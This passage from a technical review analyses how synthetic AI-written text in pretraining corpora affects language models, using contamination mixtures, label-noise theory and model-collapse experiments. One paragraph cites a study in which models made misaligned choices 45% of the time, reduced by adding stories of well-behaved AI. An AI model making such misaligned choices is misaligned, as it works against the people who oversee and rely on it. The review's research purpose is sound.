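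The context share also changes during a reply, because the words already written become part of the context. Suppose the share is 2% when a question ends, and a stock opening phrase is 50 times as common in synthetic answers as in human ones. If the model produces that phrase, the context share for the rest of the reply rises to about 51%. The formula for whole replies still holds, but a small contamination share can lead to an occasional reply that is largely in the style of another language model, with most replies unchanged.

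Replacing cross-entropy with a more robust loss would not help the ideal learner. The robust methods that Welz studies compare how often each category occurs with the probability that the fitted model gives it, and reduce the influence of categories where the two differ greatly. This works when the model is too simple to fit the contamination. In a questionnaire, for example, careless respondents produce combinations of answers that a simple model of personality can't reproduce, so these combinations stand out. But a model with a free probability for a single yes/no question can fit any frequency exactly, so every estimator in Welz's family returns the plain proportion in the sample. A language model with unlimited capacity can likewise fit the next-token frequencies exactly in every context.

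Chen and colleagues show that some error is unavoidable for any method. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If two clean distributions are no more than ε/(1 − ε) apart, where ε is the contaminated fraction, contamination can make them look identical. For a yes/no behaviour, the distance is the difference between the two rates. Suppose that 60% of the answers in a corpus are A and that 10% of the corpus is contaminated. The clean rate could be anywhere from 55.6%, if every contaminated answer is A, to 66.7%, if none is. This range is about 11 points wide, and with 2% contamination it would be about 2 points. More text of the same kind can't narrow it. To do that, a developer needs information from outside the mixture, such as publication dates, a detector's scores or a separate sample of synthetic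 text.

### Whether existing noise raises the threshold

The mixture formula shows why a few per cent of synthetic text could matter even though models trained on junk-filled web text have succeeded.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. In good human writing, 60% of the answers are A and 40% are B, while in synthetic text the answer is always B. If a fraction s of the corpus's text on this question is synthetic and the rest is good human writing, the ideal learner gives A a probability of 0.6(1 − s). When s exceeds 16.7%, this probability falls below 0.5 and B becomes the more likely answer.

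The effect of noise is easiest to see through A's lead over B. In good writing the lead is 20 points, and in synthetic text it is −100. Each percentage point of the corpus that changes from good writing to synthetic text therefore lowers the lead by 1.2 points, and 20 / 1.2 = 16.7. Now suppose that noise already makes up 10% of the corpus and stays there, while synthetic text takes the place of good writing:

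| Existing noise | A's lead before any synthetic text | Synthetic share at which B overtakes A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 points | 16.7% |
| 10%, half A and half B | 18 points | 15.0% |
| 10%, always B | 8 points | 6.7% |
| 10%, always A | 28 points | 23.3% |

Noise that favours neither A nor B lowers the threshold a little, because it displaces good writing. Noise that favours B lowers it a lot, because it has already removed most of A's lead. Only noise that pushes against the effect of synthetic text raises the threshold, and there is no general reason to expect old spam to do that. Noise that never occurs in this context, such as strings of random characters, doesn't change the threshold there. Baseline noise therefore gives no general protection against synthetic text. The success of earlier models shows that the right answers kept their lead despite the noise, but not how large the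 remaining lead was.

The condition for B to overtake A in a corpus without noise, (1 − s) · 0.6 = 1/2, has the same form as the equation for the median. The more likely of two answers behaves like a median, in that a larger majority takes more contamination to overturn. A synthetic share of 2% can overturn the preferred answer only where A had less than 51.0% of the good writing, and a share of 10% only where A had less than 55.6%. If synthetic text gives B 70% of the time instead of always, the threshold in the original example doubles to 33%.

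Whether users notice depends on how the assistant picks its answers. If it always gives the most likely one, it switches from A to B when B's probability passes 50%. If it samples in proportion to the probabilities, B's share of the answers rises gradually from 40%, with no jump at 50%. A test that looks only at the top answer could therefore miss most of the shift and then exaggerate the last part of it.

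The calculation so far has synthetic text displacing good writing. More generally, if synthetic text makes up a share s of the context and replaces text in which the rate of the behaviour was r_R, the rate moves by

s(r_Q − r_R)

The effect of synthetic text depends on how it compares with the text it replaces, not with the corpus average, so the same 10% share can harm a model, leave it unchanged or improve it. In the corpus where 10% is spam that always gives B, A starts at 54%. If synthetic text that also always gives B replaces all the spam, A stays at 54%. If it replaces only good writing, B overtakes A when synthetic text reaches 6.7% of the corpus. If it replaces equal amounts of spam and good writing, B overtakes A at 13.3%. If the synthetic text gives A half the time and replaces all the spam, A rises to 59%.

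Both kinds of replacement probably happen on the web, judging by the sites that He, Govindan and colleagues examined. An experiment that mixes synthetic text into a carefully cleaned human corpus measures only the more harmful kind, so it may overstate the effect on a corpus where much of the synthetic text replaces spam.

### Where the derivation fails for real networks

Real corpora are finite, and many contexts are rare. Suppose 20 passages cover an obscure subject and the expected synthetic share is 10%. There is a 12% chance that none of the 20 is synthetic and a 13% chance that at least four are. A small overall share can leave most rare subjects untouched and still make up most of the text on a few.

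For common contexts, contamination matters more relative to other errors as the corpus grows. Chen and colleagues find that when estimating the centre of a p-dimensional normal distribution from n observations, a fraction ε of them contaminated, the best achievable squared error is of the order of p/n or ε², whichever is larger. More data reduces only the first term. The same applies to estimating a simple rate. If the true rate is 10%, chance error is about 3 points with 100 passages and 0.3 points with 10,000. A contamination bias of 1 point would be hard to detect with 100 passages, but it would be the main source of error with 10,000.

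Real networks also have limited capacity and training time, so they don't fit every part of the mixture equally well. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025), Ru, Xie and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized models (124 million parameters) on 8 billion tokens of web text with random tokens added. Random sequences almost never share a context with real text, so the noise's context share in real contexts is close to zero, and an ideal learner would have no extra loss on clean text at any ε. In the experiment, 5% noise raised the loss on clean text by 0.2%, and 20% noise raised it by about 1%.

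Part of that increase came from training steps spent on noise, since the gap narrowed when Ru and colleagues compared models that had seen the same amount of clean text. The result supports using the context share instead of ε, but it is weak evidence about synthetic text, because the networks learned the random sequences very slowly and fluent prose is much easier to learn. This kind of noise is more like the random label errors that image classifiers tolerate than like AI-written articles.

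The derivation also treats every context separately, which networks don't do. Almost any prompt longer than a few sentences is new, so P(x) and Q(x) are both zero and the context share is undefined. Defining it requires grouping similar contexts, but the relevant grouping is the one the network learns, and nobody can determine that from the corpus. Text in one context can also change behaviour in another that looks unrelated.

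The stories about well-behaved AI that Tice and colleagues added show how much a source's effective share can differ from its overall share. They were only about 1% of the training text, yet they cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Even if the stories contained no misaligned choices, the formula gives that drop only if they made up 80% of the text in the relevant context, which would have to be about 400 times as common in the stories as in the rest of the corpus. That is possible for a subject as narrow as an AI system's ethical dilemmas, but the network may equally have generalised from the stories in a way that the formula doesn't cover.

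Training order matters for a similar reason. The formula pools the whole corpus, but developers train in stages, and the last text a network sees may have influence out of proportion to its share. Olmo 3, for example, had 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of midtraining. If synthetic text made up 1% of the first stage and 20% of the second, its pooled share would be only 1.3%, but in the contexts that midtraining covers, the finished base model might behave as if the share were much nearer to 20%.

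These formulas all describe a base model, and post-training could either shrink or enlarge a shift. If the training examples and rewards cover a behaviour thoroughly, two base models that differ by 5 points may end up at nearly the same rate. If post-training makes the model more decisive without checking which answer is correct, it could turn a base model's 54% preference for A into near certainty. If synthetic text had changed the base model's preference to B, the same post-training could make B nearly certain.

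## Why models tolerate random errors

The mixture formulas suggest that a few per cent of synthetic text could shift some behaviours, but neural networks have learned to classify images from training sets in which almost nine labels in ten were wrong. Those errors were random, so they favoured no particular wrong answer and their effects largely cancelled out. How well models tolerate synthetic text depends on whether its errors also cancel out.

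Researchers call wrong answers in training data "label noise." In image classification, the label is the name of the object in a picture. In pretraining, the label is the next token, which can be any token in the model's vocabulary, about 50,000 for GPT-2.

The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) classifies label noise by how likely each true label is to turn into each wrong one. Noise is symmetric if all wrong labels are equally likely and asymmetric if some are more likely than others, as when annotators mistake wolves for dogs more often than for trucks. Noise can also depend on the example, so that a blurry photo is more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one.

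### The choice survives but the confidence shrinks

Suppose a question has K possible answers. With probability ε, someone replaces each label with one drawn uniformly at random from all K. An answer that had probability p in the clean data then has probability

q = (1 − ε)p + ε/K

in the noisy data, and an ideal learner reports q. This is Huber's mixture with a uniform contaminating distribution. Every answer gains the same ε/K, so the gap between any two answers shrinks by a factor of 1 − ε but never changes sign. The most likely answer stays the most likely for any ε below 1.

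Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, turn this into a theorem. They measure noise by the flip rate α, the probability that a label changes to a different one. A random replacement matches the original label one time in K, so α = ε(K − 1)/K. Their theorem covers classifiers whose probability estimates converge to the true frequencies in the noisy data. As the training set grows, the error rate of such a classifier on clean data approaches the lowest possible, provided that

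α < (K − 1)/K

At the limit, ε is 1 and the labels contain no information. With ten classes, the limit is 90%. The researchers trained convolutional networks on two ten-class image datasets, and the networks lost accuracy only slowly until the noise came close to that limit.

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) had already shown that a network can learn from mostly random labels. Its training data included 100 randomly labelled images of handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one. On average, 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 for pure guessing, yet a convolutional network reached 91% accuracy on clean test images. The network needed more data as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels per correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50.

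The same formula damages confidence at much lower noise levels. Take a question with four possible answers, a true probability of 0.9 for the best one, and ε = 0.2. The model reports 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.77. It still chooses the best answer and is right 90% of the time, but it now understates its confidence by 13 points. In general the understatement is

ε(p − 1/K)

which in this example is 1.3 points at ε = 2% and 6.5 points at ε = 10%. If a developer can accept a gap of up to 5 points, the tolerance threshold for calibration is 7.7%, while the threshold for the choice of answer is 100%. This is the simplest reason to expect some behaviours to be more fragile than others. The choice itself is only safe if the assistant always gives the most likely answer. If it samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, its error rate rises from 10% to 23%.

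Khan and Misri (2026) saw this pattern in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They fine-tuned a small model to pick one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket, using 2,818 examples that a language model had written and labelled. Changing 10% of the labels at random moved accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is within chance variation. But average confidence fell by 11 points relative to accuracy, from 6.6 points above it to 4.6 below. The formula predicts a fall of about 9 points for a model that starts about 93% confident. The result with changed labels comes from a single training run, so the close match may be partly luck.

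### Random tokens in pretraining

*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (Peng and Jin, 2025) tests the formula on a language model. Peng and Jin trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on web text, substituting random tokens for some of those the models had to predict. When half of these targets were random, the loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59. This rise of 0.72, which they call modest, means that the model's typical probability for the right token fell by about half. The formula predicts a rise of about ln 2, or 0.69, because the vocabulary is so large that ε/K is negligible and q is about p/2.

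For smaller shares, the predicted rise is −ln(1 − ε), which is 0.02 at 2% and 0.105 at 10%. Peng and Jin kept the amount of clean text constant, so these figures leave out any harm from displacing good text. At the highest noise level, they also had to use batches twelve times as large to keep training stable.

When Ru and colleagues added random sequences to a corpus, the loss rose by only about 0.2% at a 5% share and 1% at 20%. If the same share of random tokens had been scattered through ordinary text as targets, the formula would give rises of about 1.8% and 7.8%, using Peng and Jin's 2.87 as the baseline loss. Ru and colleagues attribute the small effect to what they call disjoint supports, meaning that the noise and the clean text have no contexts in common.

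Learning the noise might still cost a network of limited capacity something on clean text. Let p_c and p_n be the typical probabilities that a network trained on clean text gives to the right token in clean text and in noise. Suppose that raising p_n by δ/k means lowering p_c by δ. Ru and colleagues prove that no such trade can lower the overall loss as long as

ε ≤ k·p_n / (p_c + k·p_n)

Below that share, the network does best by ignoring the noise. They argue that k is large for random tokens because predicting them even slightly better would make the network much worse on clean data.

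For an ideal learner, a similar result holds even without disjoint contexts. If a share ε of whole pages comes from another source, the learner still gives every clean page at least 1 − ε times the probability it would have given that page without contamination. The loss summed over the page therefore rises by at most −ln(1 − ε). At 10% this is 0.105, or about 0.0001 per token on a page of 1,000 tokens. Errors scattered through the text can add 0.105 at every token because the model can't predict where the next one will occur, whereas the first few words of a page from another source usually identify the source.

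Rolnick and colleagues found a comparable effect with images. Diluting a dataset of photos with randomly labelled white noise did not reduce accuracy at any noise level. Randomly labelled photos from a similar dataset did about half as much harm as mislabelled photos from the original one.

Ru and colleagues' results give little support to their abstract's warning that random noise may also hurt performance on downstream tasks. The team trained linear classifiers on the models' internal features for four text classification tasks. Average accuracy was 71.2% without noise, and 71.3%, 71.1% and 71.3% with 1%, 5% and 20% random tokens. The paper's reported 1.5% drop comes from another model, whose 5% noise came from a narrow band of the vocabulary. That model had a lower loss on clean text than the one with 5% uniformly random tokens, so the drop could not have been predicted from the loss.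 The drop disappeared when a small neural network replaced the linear classifier.

### When random noise still matters

More recent experiments have found larger effects. Guo and colleagues replaced whole training sequences with random tokens and tested how well models predicted the last word of a passage. In models with 1 billion parameters, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) rose from 114 without noise to 130 with 5% noise, 142 with 10% and 160 with 15%. These models were trained on only about 1.6 billion tokens, so some of the damage probably came from losing clean text that would still have improved them.

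As training went on, the models also increasingly used random tokens to predict other random tokens, which can't work because each token was drawn independently. A short warm-up on artificial sequences with learnable patterns reduced this. With the warm-up, 15% noise raised perplexity by 23% instead of 40%.

Random noise can also make training fail altogether. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting random tokens into a clean corpus and repeating each run 20 times. Failures were most common when the noise used only a few distinct tokens, as strings of digits do, and when the network had many layers. At 5% noise, a 35-layer model failed in 15% of runs, while none of the runs on clean data failed. QK-layernorm, a standard adjustment to the attention layers, prevented every failure in the 540-million-parameter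 models on which it was tested, even at 70% noise. A developer would notice a failed run immediately, so this is a different problem from a gradual change in honesty or refusals.

When clean text is scarce and a model sees it many times, some noise helps. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that randomly replacing 5%, 15% or 30% of tokens lowered the loss on fresh text, with the best result at 15%. According to Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, replacement pulls predictions toward the corpus average, which always introduces some bias but helps once a model has started to memorise its training text. In their tests, the final loss fell on nine of ten corpora. The same pull toward the average makes a well-calibrated model underconfident but can improve the calibration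 of an overconfident one.

### Why synthetic text is closer to asymmetric noise

Synthetic web text lacks the properties that make random tokens harmless. It is fluent, so a network learns it easily. It covers the same questions and subjects as human text, so the two share many contexts. Its errors also tend to be consistent, because one model may write millions of pages and different models learn from similar data.

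Khan and Misri offer a little evidence of consistent errors. They had a language model from a different family label their test examples, then compared its answers with the original ones. In 33 cases, the two answers were different named options. In 16 of those, the model picked the same wrong option that the fine-tuned models most often confused with the original answer.

Consistent errors can overturn the right answer at much lower noise levels than random errors. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, show that the limit of (K − 1)/K can fall to 50% when each label always changes to the same wrong one. The limit is even lower if errors go in only one direction and the right answer was not certain to begin with. The table shows the flip rate at which the right answer loses its lead on a question with four possible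 answers.

| How labels change | Right answer has 100% of clean labels | Right answer has 60%, a rival 40% |
|---|---|---|
| To any wrong answer, equally often | 75% | 75% |
| Right answer and rival swap, at the same rate | 50% | 50% |
| Right answer changes to rival, never back | 50% | 17% |

How disputed the question was makes no difference in the first two rows. It matters a lot in the last row, because no answers switch back to the right one. The last row is the earlier case of synthetic text that always gives answer B.

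Priebe and colleagues quote an older result that puts a number on the damage when there are two answers. If a share α of one answer's labels flips and a share β of the other's, with both below one half, the error rate on clean data can exceed the lowest possible rate by a factor of up to

1 + 2|α − β| / (1 − 2·max(α, β))

If the two rates are equal, the factor is 1 and the error rate does not rise. If only one answer's labels flip, the factor is at most 1.04 at a flip rate of 2% and 1.25 at 10%. At the 10% flip rate, a classifier with a 10% error rate could end up at 12.5%. The full increase requires all of the original errors to come from closely disputed questions. This would happen if about 22% of questions were split roughly 56 to 44 in favour of the answer whose labels flip, and the answers to the rest were certain.

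More data doesn't remove this kind of error. *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise* (2019) studies a classifier that copies the labels of the most similar training examples. With asymmetric noise, it never reaches the best possible error rate, however many examples it gets. A modified version that corrects for the noise does reach it, under certain assumptions.

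One-way errors also distort confidence unevenly. Suppose that 20% of all labels change to answer B, whatever they were before. Where the model would have given A a probability of 90%, it now gives 72%, and where it would have given B 90%, it now gives 92%. A developer can undo symmetric noise with one formula, p = (q − ε/K)/(1 − ε), but here the correction depends on the answer, so the developer would need to know which answers the synthetic text is biased toward. Training on a model's own output can cause overconfidence in another way, which the section on calibration covers.

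Experiments broadly agree with the theory. Khan and Misri found that changing 20% of labels at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while changing 20% to the option most easily confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points, nearly as much as changing 40% at random. Rolnick and colleagues used 20 noisy labels per correct one and biased the wrong labels toward particular classes. The bias did little extra harm until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one.

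Noise that depends on the example can be even worse. Oyen and colleagues trained a small network on artificial data with ten classes. They concentrated the errors on examples far from any class boundary and changed each label to the most plausible wrong one. Accuracy fell clearly at noise levels of 10% and 20%, well below the 50% limit. The context share explains this drop, because 10% noise overall can be a majority in one region of the data.

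Errors that carry through a text also depart from randomness. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, fine-tuned a model on 20,000 arithmetic problems with written-out working. It learned addition perfectly even when 70% of the digits in the working were corrupted at random, because it could infer the pattern from other steps. When an error instead fed into every later step, much lower noise levels hurt performance. A language model writes each sentence to fit the ones before it, so a false claim early in a synthetic page is likely to act like the second kind of error.

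However, the most direct comparison of synthetic and random text found that random text did more harm, at least as measured by average loss. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, replaced 10% of a corpus, in stretches of 32 tokens, with either random tokens or text from a language model. Random tokens raised the loss on clean human text by 0.025 to 0.028. Model-generated text raised it by 0.018 when the model always took the most likely token, and by 0.009 when it sampled.

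To explain the difference, Yuan and colleagues separated two effects of a training token. The model learns to predict the token and to use it as context for predicting later ones. They replaced single words with either random tokens or plausible but wrong words, with each change affecting only one of these at a time. Plausible words did less harm than random ones as prediction targets, because the model already assigned them higher probability. They did more harm as context, because the model learned to rely on words that did not fit what followed. Synthetic text showed the same pattern.

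The experiment probably overstates the harm that AI text does as context on ordinary web pages, because the original human text resumed after 32 tokens, whereas a page written entirely by AI follows from its own earlier words. But a small rise in loss is weak evidence about any particular behaviour. At a 10% share, synthetic pages can add at most 0.105 to the loss per page, the same limit as for garbage. That increase would be too small to notice if spread over 1,000 tokens, but it is large enough to allow a 10-point shift in probability at a single token, such as the word that decides between a yes and a no.

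## What synthetic text does to overall capability

Many researchers who study synthetic training text look for model collapse, a term that covers everything from a slightly higher loss to a model that writes gibberish. Theorists have proved that a 1% synthetic share can cause collapse, and also that models can avoid it at much higher shares. These results are compatible because the proofs use different definitions of collapse and different assumptions about where the synthetic text comes from.

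### Replacing human data or adding to it

In recursive training, each model after the first trains on data generated by the one before it. Early studies assumed that each model's output replaces all earlier data, so only the first model trains on human data. Later studies assumed that synthetic data is added to all the earlier data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that accumulation is more realistic, since earlier data remains on the internet after a model is trained.

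Whether synthetic data replaces earlier data or is added to it matters even for a model that only estimates an average. Suppose the first generation averages n human measurements with variance σ², giving an expected squared error of σ²/n. If each later generation averages only n values generated by the one before, each adds another σ²/n, and after ten generations the expected error is ten times the original. If each generation instead averages all the data so far, the expected error after ten generations is only 1.55 times the original. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) proves that this error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the original, even with no new human data after the first generation.

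Even replacement can take a very long time to ruin a model completely. Schaeffer and colleagues consider a process that draws D samples from a list of possible outcomes and uses their frequencies as the next distribution. The process eventually produces only one outcome, but the expected number of rounds before that happens is proportional to D times the entropy of the original distribution. With as much text as the public web holds, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. Rare outcomes disappear much sooner. An outcome expected to appear once in D samples has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round.

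### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, sometimes several in the same paper.

| Definition | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic increase in loss | Loss on real data rises sharply, though papers often leave "sharply" undefined |
| Any increase in loss | Loss on real data is higher than it would be without synthetic data |
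| Diverging loss | Loss grows without limit over successive models |
| Collapsing variance | Outputs become nearly identical |
| Changed scaling law | Extra data lowers the loss more slowly, or stops lowering it |
| Lost or blended modes | Whole kinds of real data disappear from the outputs or merge |
| Lost tails | Rare kinds of real data disappear from the outputs |
| Hallucinated data | Models produce things that the real distribution does not contain |

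Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same result if they define collapse differently. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round of training and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but another group cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

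Schaeffer and colleagues gave more weight to studies with realistic assumptions. They forecast that loss will not rise catastrophically or without limit, but that models will lose some rare kinds of data. How much they will lose, and how fast, is unclear. Schaeffer and colleagues also think scaling laws may change. None of their eight definitions of model collapse mentions calibration or refusals, and only the last comes close to honesty.

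### A single round with a fixed mismatch

A developer asking whether 2% or 10% of the training text can be synthetic is training one model, once, on a mixture of real and synthetic text. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number by multiplying each of d inputs by a weight and adding the results. The real examples follow one set of weights, w, and the synthetic examples follow another, w + δ. The model is tested only on real examples.

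With plenty of data, the fitted weights are a blend of the two sets:

(1 − ε)w + ε(w + δ) = w + εδ

If the inputs are independent and have unit variance, the squared prediction error from this shift is ε² times the squared length of δ. Dohmatob and colleagues treat δ as random with covariance matrix Δ, so on average the extra error is

ε² · tr Δ

where tr Δ (the trace of Δ) is the expected squared length of δ. This is the squared bias of a mean under Huber contamination, because a contaminating source whose mean is too high by δ raises the overall mean by εδ.

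Ordinary sampling error comes on top. With n examples and noise of variance σ²,

test error ≈ σ² · d/n + ε² · tr Δ

More data reduces only the first term, so the total can't fall below the second. The table shows the second term's size when σ² and tr Δ are both 1.

| Synthetic share | Floor | Examples per parameter at which ordinary error equals the floor | Increase in error at 200 examples per parameter |
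|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 3% |
| 2% | 0.0004 | 2,500 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 100 | 208% |

The last column uses a fuller formula, with an extra term that shrinks as the data grows. A language model with 1 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens has 200 tokens per parameter, although a token is not equivalent to a regression example.

"Collapse" here means that more data eventually stops helping. With a 1% synthetic share and 10,000 examples per parameter, the error is about 0.0002, compared with 0.0001 for a model trained only on real data. More data can at best halve the 0.0002. The model is still very accurate, since its typical error from contamination is only a hundredth of the standard deviation of the noise. The level at which error stops falling is proportional to the mismatch between synthetic and real data, tr Δ. If tr Δ is 0.1, a 1% share adds less error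 than the model would have anyway until there are 100,000 examples per parameter. Nobody has estimated a comparable mismatch for AI-written web text.

Dohmatob and colleagues count as synthetic any training data whose distribution differs from that of the test data. This includes the spam and boilerplate that filled web corpora before 2022, so the theorem applies to them too. By this standard, any model trained on raw web text and tested on good prose had already collapsed, though such models were still useful.

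The evidence from language models is weaker than the theorem. The researchers trained GPT-2 models on simple children's stories mixed with imitations written by another GPT-2 model. Moderate amounts of imitation made loss fall more slowly as the training data grew, and the researchers expected a plateau to follow. Mixtral, a larger language model, had written the "real" stories, so the experiment compared two kinds of synthetic text.

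Synthetic text can also do harm by leaving things out. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple learner that memorises facts, using synthetic data that covers only the most common ones. A learner trained only on synthetic data never picks up the rest, so its error stops falling as more data is added. If any of the data is real, the error eventually falls again, as if the learner had trained on the real data alone. In one of the paper's examples, where error falls with the cube root of the amount of data, a 2% synthetic share raises the final error by only 0.7%, and a 10% share raises it by 3.6%.

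This recovery depends on each question having a single right answer that the synthetic data never contradicts. Ordinary prose can continue in many ways, and if synthetic text contains these continuations in different proportions than human text does, some error remains however much data the learner gets. This applies to hedging, since the same answer can be written with or without a hedge. A small share of AI text that only omits obscure facts should therefore do little lasting damage, while a small share that hedges more often than people do leaves a permanent shift in how often the model hedges.

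### When the synthetic text improves too

The floor exists because the mismatch never shrinks. *Strong Model Collapse* also covers the case where each round of training mixes fresh real data with the output of the previous round's model. The mismatch then shrinks as the models improve, so the floor disappears and the error settles at 1/(1 − ε²) times the ordinary error, where ε is the synthetic share. A 10% share raises the error by about 1%.

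Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, prove a more general result for data that accumulates. Each round adds some human data and some output from the latest model, and the next model trains on everything so far. Let α be the human share of each addition, so α = 1 − ε. Suppose that with n human examples and no contamination, the distance between the model and the true distribution falls at least as fast as n^(−p). After t contaminated rounds, the distance falls at least as fast as

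t^(−min(p, α))

apart from a logarithmic factor when p and α are equal. For many simple estimates p is 1/2, so contamination lowers this guaranteed rate only when less than half of the new data is human. With α = 0.5 or more, halving the distance takes four times as many rounds. With α = 0.25, it takes 16 times as many.

Amin and colleagues find the same threshold of one half when the task is to estimate an average. Their exact formula implies that contamination increases error below the threshold too. In the long run, a synthetic share of ε multiplies the squared error by about 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.04 for a 2% share, 1.25 for 10%, and 3.3 for 35%, Pew's estimate for pages dated after ChatGPT's release. At 10%, discarding the synthetic text would be better if a developer could identify it, since losing a tenth of the data multiplies the error by only 1.11.

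Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter GPT model for 50 rounds on Wikipedia text and its own output. When all the text was synthetic, the output lost almost all its diversity. When 10% of each round's text was human, perplexity on human text kept improving. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) describes similar chains of GPT-2 models over seven generations, with synthetic shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Neither experiment tested a synthetic share of 2% or 10%.

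The convergence theorem applies imperfectly to language models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that cross-entropy loss does not directly satisfy their assumptions. They also assume that the synthetic data comes straight from a model trained to match human data. Much of the AI text on the web presumably comes from assistants, and developers use post-training to make assistants write differently from people. Better models may make fewer factual errors, but they won't necessarily lose a trained habit of hedging or refusing. The fixed mismatch in *Strong Model Collapse* probably describes such habits better. Wang and colleagues similarly prove that if bias in the human data stays constant, recursive training converges to the biased distribution.

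### How ordinary training can preserve a mistake

Pretraining is a form of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. Plain ERM weights every example equally, whether a human or a model wrote it. Amin and colleagues prove that repeated ERM can preserve a mistake forever, even if correct human data keeps arriving.

In their example, a classifier is trained on sets of n examples, in which one rare case appears once on average. When n is large, the first training set misses this case about 37% of the time, in which case the first model has to guess its label. If the guess is wrong, the synthetic labels in later rounds repeat the mistake. Each time the case appears, its label is synthetic and wrong with probability ε, or human and right with probability 1 − ε. The next model predicts whichever label has been more common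 so far.

If ε is below one half, the right labels eventually outnumber the wrong ones. If ε is above one half, there is a 2ε − 1 probability that the wrong labels outnumber the right ones from the start and always will. When ε is 60%, that probability is 20%.

A contamination share of 2% or 10% looks safe by this standard, but Amin and colleagues assume that the synthetic share is the same for every case. On the web, more than half of the text about an obscure subject could be synthetic, and successive models might then keep repeating an error that hardly affects their average loss.

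A better learning method can find the right answer at any synthetic share below 100%. If a label differs from the one the previous model would have given, a person must have supplied it, so the method treats that label as reliable and all others as unknown. Developers can't easily use this method on web text, because the AI-generated part comes from many models and most prose has no single correct label.

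### What large mixture experiments found

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to make three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rephrased in a clear, encyclopaedic style, web pages rephrased as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages. They mixed each kind with unfiltered Common Crawl text and measured loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 other collections of English text.

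| Synthetic text in the mix | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| 33% rephrased | Reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large data budgets |
| 67% rephrased | Similar to 33% |
| 100% rephrased | No clear advantage |
| 33% textbook-style | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| 67% textbook-style | Worse |
| 100% textbook-style | Much worse |

About 400 further models covered smaller steps in the share of synthetic text, including 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. For rephrased text, the share with the lowest loss settled at around 30% as models and datasets grew, though this figure is approximate because no shares between 20% and 50% were tested. For textbook-style text, the best share was often below 5% in the smaller runs and rose with scale.

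The 30% figure is the share that lowered the loss most. It is not a tolerance threshold, since the loss at 67% was still below that of web text alone. It also applies only to text that the researchers generated with a model and prompts they chose.

*Strong Model Collapse* assumes that the real training data matches the test data, so its prediction that any synthetic share hurts may not apply to the experiments by Kang and colleagues, who started from unfiltered web pages. Their rephrased text probably replaced a lot of junk, which can improve a model even if the replacement is imperfect. Closer resemblance to the test data doesn't seem to explain the gain, because the word frequencies in raw Common Crawl were closer to those in the test sets than the synthetic text's were. Their results for textbook-style text were more like what the collapse literature predicts.

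Niklaus and colleagues later found benefits at even higher shares. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens and varied the rephrased share from 10% to 90%. At every share, the average score over twelve benchmarks was higher than the 13.8 achieved with the best web corpus, and it peaked at 16.8 when 60% to 80% of the text was synthetic. The best share was higher than in Kang's study, possibly because these models trained on pages rewritten as structured material, such as tables or maths problems, or because the researchers measured benchmark scores instead of loss.

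The average again hid large changes in both directions. Rewriting pages as tables, each with a question and answer, raised the score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, by 18.7 points but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, from 9.25 to 7.66. Niklaus and colleagues warn that some of the gain may come from synthetic text resembling the benchmarks' format. For all four rewriting formats, training on synthetic text alone gave a lower average than mixing it with web text.

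They also found that uniform text was worse training material. When they asked one small model for maths problems, 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with "Problem:". Another model's outputs had 1,897 different openings, and models trained on them scored higher even though the solutions were often incomplete. This is a reason for caution about AI-written web pages, which Dolezal and colleagues found to be more alike than other pages.

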